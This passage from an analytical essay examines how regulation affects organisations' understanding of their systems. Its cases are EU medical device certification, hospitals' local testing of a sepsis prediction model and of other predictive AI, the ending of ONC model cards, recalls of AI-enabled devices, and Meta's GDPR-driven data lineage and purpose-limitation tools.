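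Most firms send in an incomplete file and then repair it. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies (27%) considered more than half of the submissions they received complete, even before judging the content, compared with 10 of 32 (31%) in October 2022. The industry doesn't seem to be learning how to comply, although experienced firms may have applied first, leaving less prepared ones for later. According to IPN, the file spends 58% of the certification time with the manufacturer. Some manufacturers may use this time to run tests they should have run years ago, which would improve their understanding. Others may be rewriting sections that the reviewer found unclear. The survey measures how long the work takes but doesn't distinguish between these kinds of work.

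### Small firms and small markets

Some of the evidence on withdrawn products comes from a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product range to cope with the rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. This is good evidence that the regulation affected what firms sell, but it does not establish that small manufacturers left the market, because a company can drop a product and survive.

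The regulation may select by each device's sales more than by the firm's size. Suppose a certificate and the evidence behind it cost 500,000 euros over five years, or 100,000 a year. A catheter for newborns that sells 200 units a year at a profit of 400 euros each earns 80,000, so even the largest manufacturer would lose money by certifying it. A firm with 20 employees could still profit from certifying a device that earned a million. The example fits the European Parliament's (2024) observation that financial and administrative problems persisted particularly for children's devices and for orphan devices, which treat rare conditions.

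Small firms still have a disadvantage because they have fewer other products to sell while they wait for certification. A start-up that spends 150,000 euros a month and has one product would spend 2.7 million euros during an 18-month certification before making its first European sale. A large manufacturer also loses sales of the new device, but revenue from its other devices covers salaries in the meantime. A proper test of the firm-size claim would compare how many small and large manufacturers stopped selling in Europe after 2021, and count separately those that a larger firm bought. The notified bodies' figures cannot be used for this comparison because they count applications and certificates, not firms.

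### Whether devices became safer

The costs might be justified if the regulation kept dangerous devices off the market, but no study seems to have shown whether it has. The Commission must finish evaluating the regulation by May 2027. A good evaluation will be hard because many devices are still sold under old certificates, and manufacturers chose which devices to move to the new rules first.

Hip and knee implants may offer a way to avoid this problem. Several European countries keep registers of how often surgeons have to replace each model. Researchers could compare the models that manufacturers withdrew after 2017 with those they kept. If the withdrawn models had failed more often, the regulation probably selected for better devices. If they had lasted as long but sold less, it probably selected for devices that sold well. To look for improvement, they could check whether manufacturers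 that had to collect new clinical evidence then changed a design or warned surgeons about risks to a group of patients.

### The proposed simplification

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation, drawing on an evaluation that was still under way. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* (2025) describes lighter requirements for clinical evidence, less involvement by notified bodies and clearer rules on classification. The proposal would also change how the EU AI Act applies to devices.

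The European Parliament's health committee approved its version on December 3, 2026, largely keeping the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position on December 8, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Neither position is law, and the two institutions still have to agree on a common text.

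Manufacturers mostly support the reform. MedTech Europe (2026), their European association, backs removing the current five-year limit on certificates and simplifying the procedures for changing a certified device. It argues that both changes would cut red tape while maintaining a high level of safety. *MDR-Reform*, by the German manufacturers' association Pharma Deutschland, estimates that the reform could save 3.3 billion euros a year. This estimate comes from an interested party and does not measure what the regulation has cost so far.

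Patient groups have been more cautious, though they have not opposed simplification itself. When manufacturers were pressing for changes in 2024, the European Patients Forum warned against "quick fixes" and against rushing amendments through in the new Commission's first 100 days (Euronews, 2024). The International Diabetes Federation insists in *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) that patient safety remain central. Patients can be hurt by a bad implant, but also by losing a good one that sold too few units. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, supported simplification by 191 votes to none on the understanding that it would fully protect patients.

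The strongest criticism comes from TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, which warned after the committee's vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn fees from such checks. The association suggests lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with demonstrably high quality, and unchanged requirements for everyone else.

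This is close to what the FDA tried in its pilot with outside appraisers, and it could save good manufacturers a lot of money. Much depends on how a manufacturer demonstrates its quality. PIP could have shown ten years of certificates and a series of satisfactory audits. It would have had more trouble passing an unannounced visit, a laboratory test of a few implants from a hospital's stock, or a comparison of its rupture rate with other brands.

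## AI tools in American hospitals

American hospitals usually get their prediction tools from the company that supplies their electronic health records, which makes the hospitals deployers. Much of what they need to know depends on their own patients and staff, so it is not in the maker's documentation. A hospital needs to know how accurate a tool is on its patients, which patients the tool fails, and what nurses and doctors do when it raises an alert.

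### A sepsis model at four health systems

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early sepsis is easier to treat but harder to recognize. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of health record software to American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as a regression with static coefficients, so the formula did not adapt to a hospital's patients.

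Outside researchers then tested the sepsis model, and several tests found that it performed poorly. Andrew Wong and other researchers published the best-known one in 2021. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 for the first version in outside tests, so it was useful at some hospitals and no better than guessing at others. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on the order comes too late to help much.

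Those results are now dated. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

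| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Of every 1,000 patients in Michigan, 41 develop sepsis and the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or 163 people, so only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) develop sepsis. This share depends partly on how common sepsis is, which is why MetroHealth, despite having the best AUC, has a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. The same formula gives the share of approved firms that understand their systems, with firms in place of patients.

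Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. That was a fair summary, but a hospital could not have used it to predict whether its own result would be closer to Michigan's or MetroHealth's. It also could not have relied on another hospital's alert score. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit before they had a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The model seems to do worse on sepsis that begins in the hospital than on sepsis that patients arrive with. Wong and colleagues found no clear sign that it was less accurate for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity once they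 accounted for how common sepsis was in that group.

Even a hospital that knows all this has to decide what staff should do with an alert. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case that will occur within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, that is roughly two to three hours of work per case. The hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but does not make them more accurate. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

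An accurate alert may also come after staff have already recognized the problem. The researchers therefore tested whether the model could identify cases before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The new version remained fairly accurate on this test, but the old version did not. In the cases the new version caught, it was ahead of the doctors by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

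### How many hospitals test their tools

In 2025 Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national studies of this question in *Health Affairs*. They used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey with responses from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* specifies that these hospitals had tested most or all of their models. Testing was more common at hospitals that developed models themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system.

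A later wave of the survey found more testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that the share of users that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. (Their figure for accuracy in 2023 differs slightly from Nong's.) The 2024 results varied a good deal by type of hospital:

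| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 72% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |

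Hospital size made less difference than belonging to a hospital system. Large hospitals were nine percentage points more likely than small ones to test AI tools for accuracy, but the gap between system members and independent hospitals was 35 points, up from 22 in 2023. A small hospital in a system can presumably rely on analysts at headquarters.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the survey, which asked whether anyone had evaluated the models with data "from your hospital or health system". A rural hospital could truthfully say yes if its parent company had tested the model only on patients in a distant city. For-profit hospitals also reported the same rate of evaluation for accuracy as for bias, 85% in the first year and 83% in the second, which may mean that a few chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

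Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in health systems to use predictive AI, and those that use it test it less. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, and about 59% of those had not tested most of their models for accuracy or did not know whether they had. That is about 22% of all independent hospitals. The same calculation gives about 21% for hospitals in systems, so a patient is about as likely to encounter a mostly untested set of models at one kind of hospital as at the other.

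*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the newest wave of the survey, from 2025, but reports no results on local testing, so it doesn't show whether testing has continued to spread. In that wave, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recordings of appointments. The figure for predictive AI isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it includes tools that are separate from the health record.

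### Whether money buys understanding

Hospitals with more money seem better able to understand their tools. Richwine and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 15 percentage points more likely than others to develop some of their own predictive models. Hospitals that belonged to a health system were 43 points more likely to do so than independent hospitals. Nong and colleagues think hospitals that build models also test more because both jobs need the same technical skills. This looks like selection, since a hospital that already employs data scientists can do both, and nothing in the surveys suggests that requiring hospitals to test models taught anyone these skills.

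A small hospital also has a problem that money can't easily solve, which is that it has few patients to test a model on. If a model catches a share *p* of sepsis cases and the hospital checks it on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose a model detects 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital with 2,000 visits a year, 4% of them involving sepsis, would have 80 cases with which to estimate that rate, giving a margin of error of 11 percentage points. If a minority group accounts for a tenth of those cases, the hospital has only eight for that group and a margin of 34 points, too wide to distinguish a good model from a very bad one. A health system with 50,000 visits would have 2,000 cases and a margin of two points, or seven for the minority group. In the 2024 survey, about half of small hospitals with predictive AI reported testing most of their models for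 bias. Many of them may have tested conscientiously but learned almost nothing because they had too few cases.

The surveys cover how much testing hospitals did, but not what they found or changed. American bank supervisors used to look for cases where validation had led a bank to change a model or restrict its use. The equivalent here would be a hospital changing the score that triggers an alert or switching a tool off. Hospitals had little reason to fake tests for a regulator, because no federal rule seems to have required them to check accuracy. But some of the answers suggest a gap between formal oversight and practice. In 2024, only 3% of hospitals with predictive AI said that nobody was accountable for evaluating their models, and 66% had a committee or task force for it. Yet 15% did not know what share of their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know what share had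 been tested for bias. These answers were supposed to come from the people who knew most about each hospital's information technology.

### Model cards in health record software

A hospital that cannot test a tool well depends more on what the maker discloses. Nong and colleagues suggested requiring developers to provide more information, or helping poorer hospitals do their own testing. In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software, finalized a rule requiring developers to provide more information. The rule was already in preparation at the time of the survey by Nong and colleagues. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to Becker's Hospital Review, certified developers supply more than 96% of hospitals.

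From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to show its users 31 "source attributes", a form of model card, which is a standard description of a model. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes them, they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
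- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

A card can help a hospital learn a tool's limits, but it can't replace a local test, as Epic's own accuracy figures illustrate. For example, a hospital that learns from the card that early scores are unreliable without a blood count can look up how many of its sepsis patients get one within an hour, which is much easier than validating the whole model.

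In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the cards, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC significantly scaled back its plans. It removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed to remove. But it still dropped the source attributes and the risk management duty, both of which end on December 28, 2026.

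According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's main reason for the removal was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. ONC also argued that the burden discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

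The commenters have the better argument about who the cards' readers are. A nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read 31 attributes and could not choose a different tool anyway, whereas a purchasing committee has weeks and can refuse to buy. How often clinicians open the cards is therefore a poor measure of the cards' value. Nobody seems to have counted how often committees read them or changed a decision because of one. The rule will have applied for less than two years, and the rise in testing between 2023 and 2024 came before developers had to comply, though some may have been preparing to. ONC is therefore ending the cards when neither it nor their supporters have good evidence about whether they worked.

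The effect on developers of different sizes is also uncertain. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that fewer requirements will lower barriers to entry, increase competition and give hospitals more choice. The agency expects the whole rule to save about $1.5 billion, but that covers much more than the cards. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft of the original transparency rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If the cards had mainly protected large firms from small competitors, these companies might have welcomed them. This is weak evidence, since a large firm may dislike disclosure for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

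Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A system with 50 hospitals will probably get it more easily than a single rural hospital, so the removal is likely to widen the gap that Nong and colleagues described. American banks lost similar support in April, when their supervisors stopped telling them to demand evidence from vendors.

Hospitals can also learn from their own records of how staff respond to a tool. A Medicare pilot that uses AI to review treatment requests shows how informative such records can be. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. These figures don't establish who was right, but they identify the cases that someone should examine. The public has them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued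 for the records.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Many AI tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Other hospital AI, such as software that reads scans, usually needs the agency's permission before sale. Most of these devices get it through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker may have to submit test results, but it generally does not have to run a prospective study, which would follow patients from the time the device is used. It can therefore get clearance without knowing how its software will perform in a working hospital.

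*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined recalls of these devices after authorization. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the study covered 950 devices authorized by November 2024, of which 60 (about 6%) had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, but the share of recalled devices with such an early recall may differ because the devices averaged three recalls each. A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

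Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. The study's lead author, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, told the publication that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Most devices cleared through 510(k) have not had such trials, including those that were never recalled, so the comparison between validated and unvalidated devices is better evidence than Dai's remark. We would also expect early recalls if hospitals were discovering faults that a trial could have found before sale.

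A second study, Ren and Caiani's *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), found a similar pattern. Among the 903 devices it analyzed, those with missing information about supporting clinical studies were, on average, more likely to be recalled. Neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both run more trials and build better devices. Ren and Caiani also estimate that devices with reported problems of incorrect use had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall. The plausible range is 0.97 to 10.7, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. If the effect is real, some of these failures depended on how hospital staff used the devices as well as on the software.

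TechTarget reports that most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies, and that the recalled devices of established public companies often lacked clinical validation. Such companies can usually afford a trial and a compliance department, so a lack of money probably does not explain the missing evidence. They may have skipped trials because the FDA did not require them and investors wanted an early launch. But public companies may also have more recalls because they sell more devices to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a fault, and because they report faults sooner. A fair comparison would divide recalls by the number of patients on whom hospitals had used each device.

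## GDPR records and what companies know about their data

A hospital may not understand a prediction tool because another company built it. Large internet companies can also fail to understand systems they built themselves, and EU law gives them reasons to fix this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to organizations that process personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organization can't fully meet several of its GDPR duties without knowing what data it holds, where the data go and what it uses them for.

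### Four duties that presuppose knowledge

| Duty | What the organization must do | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Records of processing (Article 30) | List its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, when it will delete them | Every use of each kind of data |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Before any processing likely to put people at high risk, describe it, justify it, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them | What the system will do and whom it could harm |
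| Purpose limitation (Article 5) | Collect data for stated purposes and avoid incompatible uses later | Which later uses draw on which data |
| Access requests (Article 15) | Give a person a copy of their data and explain its purposes and recipients, normally within a month | Everything it holds about that person |

The record is the easiest of these to produce without much understanding. It lists categories, such as "contact details" and "account security", and doesn't have to name the databases that hold the data. A lawyer can fill it in after interviewing the heads of a few departments. The GDPR as adopted exempted organizations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing was regular, risky or involved sensitive data, so many small firms needed a record too.

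An access request is harder to satisfy with a template because the person asking already knows some of the data the company should have. Purpose limitation comes closest to testing whether a company can change its systems safely, because the company may have to stop one use of some data without breaking the others.

### The history of one phone number

Facebook asked users for a phone number for two-factor authentication, which protects an account by sending a code to the phone at login. According to the technology news site Motherboard, the company also gave these numbers to advertisers and used them in its "people you may know" feature. It stopped after the news site Gizmodo and academic researchers caught it.

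Suppose a company's Article 30 record lists phone numbers with the purpose "account security". The login team wrote the entry, and it was correct at the time. Later, a nightly job starts copying the user table, including the numbers, into a data warehouse. An analyst matches the numbers against address books that other users have uploaded. An engineer turns the matches into a score for how likely two people are to know each other, and a model uses that score to suggest friends. The entry is now wrong, although nobody has changed it and the login team would still honestly give the same purpose.

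Searching the warehouse for columns called "phone" would find the copy but not the score, which contains no phone number. To correct the record, the company has to trace the data from the login page through every copy and calculation, which requires data lineage. If each dataset feeds five others, a single table has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 descendants to check after four steps. The company needs the same lineage to answer an access request in full, or to delete the number everywhere when the user leaves.

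### Ink in a lake

In 2021, privacy engineers who worked on Facebook's advertising systems wrote in an internal document that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". It therefore could not confidently promise regulators that "we will not use X data for Y purpose". The engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could put it back in the bottle. The document leaked to Motherboard, which published excerpts in 2022.

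A spokesperson answered that the document did not describe the company's "extensive processes and controls", so it was "simply inaccurate to conclude that it demonstrates non-compliance." The spokesperson said the document reflected technical solutions the company was building to scale up what it already did. Facebook also cited one existing control, a flag that travels with data when a user has opted out of its use for advertising. But its representatives conceded that it did not have technical control over every piece of data.

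The reply is partly right. The GDPR does not require automated lineage, and a company might comply through manual checks that its engineers had no reason to describe in a memo. The engineers were also asking for a large investment, which gave them a reason to describe the problem starkly. But the reply doesn't contradict what they wrote about control, and a company that can't tell where its data go has trouble showing that it uses them only for permitted purposes.

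A former employee who read the document for Motherboard pointed out that ignorance could also be useful to Facebook, which could plausibly say that it did not know what data it had and that finding out would cost too much. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that firms will be reluctant to look when they expect to be penalized for what they find.

### What the engineers told the court

Facebook engineers had to answer questions about the company's data in March 2022, at a hearing in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over the data it held on the plaintiffs. Facebook had mostly supplied what any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool, which a judge ruled insufficient in 2020. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, was trying to establish what personal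 data 55 of Facebook's subsystems might contain.

The Intercept, which first reported the transcript, describes two experienced engineers struggling to answer. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not think any single person could say what was in the 55 systems, and thought it would take "a significant team effort" to find out. Garrie assumed that somebody must have a diagram of where the data were stored, but Zarashaw said such diagrams were rare because the code at Facebook was often "its own design document". When Garrie asked how to find which systems held data that machines had inferred about users, Zarashaw did not know.

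Garrie also asked what the download file left out. Zarashaw said that looking for gaps would take even more work than creating the file had. This is a serious problem for access requests, because a user who receives a file can't tell whether it is complete, and in this case the company couldn't easily tell either.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was unsurprising that no single engineer could answer every such question. Its spokesperson called its privacy program one of the most comprehensive ever built, according to Motherboard's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*. The first point is fair, because understanding belongs to an organization rather than to any one person, and no one at a large bank could explain all its models either. Facebook was also resisting disclosure, so it had an interest in making the task sound enormous. But the engineers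 described missing documents as well as the limits of their own memories. Even a correct Article 30 record would not have helped Garrie much, because the record doesn't have to list which system holds which data.

Facebook had the capacity to comply, with revenue of about $118 billion in 2021. It had been under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2012, and in 2019 it accepted a stricter order and a $5 billion penalty. The order required a documented privacy review of every new or changed product before launch, regular checks by an outside assessor and a privacy committee on the board. It also barred the company from using phone numbers collected for account security in advertising. Like JPMorgan's model reviewers, Facebook's privacy staff had procedures that a visitor could have confirmed existed. Two years into this program, some of the company's engineers still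 thought it could not reliably trace its data.

### How Meta traces data now

Meta has since published detailed accounts of how it addressed the problem. It first needed a catalog of its data, because the structure of a table doesn't show what its numbers mean. A long number could be a time or an account ID. Meta (2025) describes a central inventory that covers more than 100 data systems and labels fields that hold, for example, an email address or a religious belief. Classifiers propose the labels and developers check them, although the system can apply high-confidence labels automatically.

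Lineage then connects the entries in the catalog. In a post on how it does this, Meta (2025) follows the religious views that a user enters in Facebook Dating. The service may use them to suggest partners, but other Facebook products may not use them to personalize what people see. Meta used to trace such data with hand-drawn diagrams and spreadsheets, which could not keep up with billions of lines of changing code. It now collects evidence automatically, in a different way for each kind of system:

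- On the web servers, one tool reads the code to find where data could go, which produces false alarms from code that never runs. A second tool samples real requests and compares what went in with what came out. If "Buddhist" goes in and a log entry containing "Buddhist" comes out, the data almost certainly flowed there.
- In the data warehouse, software reads the logged database queries and works out which columns feed which.
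- For AI models, it reads the settings of each training job, which name the tables and features the model learned from.

Engineers start with the field where the user typed an answer and follow the map from there. They discard branches that carry no information about religion and continue until they have found every relevant copy.

Comparing inputs with outputs works least well when a system transforms the data. In Meta's example, a request contains two religions, but the log records only the number 2. The values don't match, so the tool marks the connection as doubtful and leaves it for a person to judge. The friend-suggestion score made from a phone number would cause the same problem. Sampling can also miss rare flows. If a flow occurs in 100 requests a day and the tool samples one request in 10,000, it will detect the flow about once every 100 days. Meta says it measures how much of its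 data flow the map covers, but the post gives no figure.

### Controlling what data are used for

A map of a company's data does not stop anyone from misusing it. Meta's older controls checked permissions each time a program opened a dataset. If a program with permission copied the data elsewhere, someone had to make sure the copy had the right permissions too. According to Meta (2024), these checks needed frequent audits and did not scale to requirements that spanned dozens of systems.

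The replacement, called Policy Zones, attaches the restriction to the data. Its central rule is that anything made from restricted data must be at least as restricted as its source. Meta (2025) illustrates this with the information about messages, such as delivery times, that it uses to train spam filters. If an engineer writes a query that counts each user's messages and saves the result in an unlabeled table, the software stops the query and suggests how to fix it. The same check covers training jobs, so a model inherits the restrictions on the data it learned from.

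Applied strictly, this rule would soon restrict the whole data warehouse, because almost every dataset derives in part from restricted data. Engineers can therefore declare that a particular flow no longer carries the sensitive information. The declaration may be correct, as when a program opens a table but uses only a harmless column. But it is also the easiest way for a mistake to get through, because a wrong declaration removes the label and its protection from everything downstream.

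Policy Zones should make systems safer to change. Before a new restriction takes effect, the software simulates it and lists the jobs that would break, so engineers can repair them first. In 2021, the advertising engineers said they lacked something close to this. Policy Zones took years and cost more than Meta had planned. A single complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, and some systems still relied on the old checks in 2024. Marsala (2025), a Meta engineer, discussed approaches that had failed in the conference talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*.

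Neither tool covers everything an organization should understand about an AI system. Lineage can show that a dating model was trained on users' religious views, but not how much those views affect its suggestions or which users the model works badly for.

### Whether the law taught Meta anything

There is some good evidence that regulation improves companies' understanding of their data. In 2021, the company's engineers asked for better control of data because they expected a "tsunami" of privacy rules, and the tools that followed enforce purpose limitation, a GDPR principle. Tracking data lineage is expensive and restricts what product teams can do, so the company would probably have built less of it without legal pressure.

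It is harder to tell whether the GDPR or the FTC's order was responsible. In Meta's *Privacy progress update*, Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, dates the turning point to the summer of 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect and the same summer the FTC announced its order. Both applied to Meta at the same time, and no similar company was subject to only one of them. Meta also had commercial reasons to know its data better. It has pointed out that data lineage is useful for security, and engineers who train models need to know what is in their datasets.

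The timing also complicates the claim that the GDPR prompted Meta's work to understand its data, since much of that work may have begun earlier. In 2025, Meta wrote that it had begun cataloging its data a decade before, several years before the GDPR applied. Yet in 2021 its engineers described the data as a lake that nobody could sort. Both statements can be true, because a company can list millions of tables without knowing how data move between them, and Meta treats the catalog as a preliminary step that itself took years.

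Most importantly, all the descriptions of the new tools come from Meta. They are specific, and Meta admits some failures in them, which makes them more credible than a general assurance. A regulator could test them fairly cheaply by opening some user accounts, giving each a phone number that exists nowhere else, and using them for six months. It could then ask Meta to list every system that holds the numbers or anything derived from them, and an outside engineer with access to those systems could look for places missing from the list. This would repeat Garrie's question and provide better evidence than another engineering post.

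If the accounts are broadly accurate, Facebook did not learn much from the duty to keep records in the GDPR's first three years. It seems to have learned more from having to enforce a restriction on particular data, because its engineers could not block a forbidden data flow until they had found it. Only a very rich company could have paid for this solution, but few others need it, since a shop with 30 database tables can trace its customers' phone numbers in an afternoon.

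### Automating the privacy review

While it was building these tools, Meta also cut back human review. For years, risk assessors had to approve a new feature before the company could release it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet. The team would then confirm its own compliance. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

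Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. They also suggested that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company cut jobs in its risk organization in October 2025 because technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100.

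There is a reasonable case for the change. Meta says it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or about 86 per working day. Reviewers with that many to get through will give most of them little thought. If software handled 90%, they would have 180 a month left and could spend ten times as long on each.

The questionnaire is weak because it relies on what engineers know. An engineer who doesn't know that a table contains phone numbers collected for security will answer "no" when asked about them, and the software will approve the project. A human reviewer might have questioned the answer, or might have approved the project too. The software could catch the error if it checked each answer against the lineage map. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking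 exercises that miss significant risks." Meta also judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. In the terms American bank supervisors used, the change shifts influence from the challengers to the people they were supposed to challenge.

Meta has also automated more of its data labeling. Its *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) explains that a field's name is not enough to label it, because "age" may describe a person or how long a computer should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules now settle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest, which are new or ambiguous. People check the labels that Meta uses to evaluate the system, and they must approve any new rule that could change how Meta protects data.

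The design is sensible, but every later control depends on the labels. If a company has a million sensitive fields and its classifier finds 99% of them, 10,000 remain unprotected, and neither lineage nor Policy Zones will flag them as sensitive. Overall accuracy can hide these misses, because when only one field in 100 is sensitive, a classifier that labels every field harmless is right 99% of the time. Meta recognizes this and also measures how many fields of each type the classifier finds.

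Meta's data lineage map has kept growing. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026), a talk by two Meta engineers, puts it at billions of connections. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) uses the company's AI glasses to show how lineage connects what a wearer records to the models trained on it. In October 2026, two US senators opened an inquiry into allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that Meta trains AI on them, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. If the tools work as described, Meta should be able to tell the senators which models were trained on which recordings, though that would not establish whether the people recorded had consented.

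Legal pressure on Meta has continued. Also in October, a judge ordered the company to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*, 2026). The advertising engineers had warned in 2021 that poor control of data raised the risk of "misrepresentation". In November, a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If Meta wins, the FTC may find it harder to tighten the settlement's terms by itself.

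### Asking hundreds of companies for personal data

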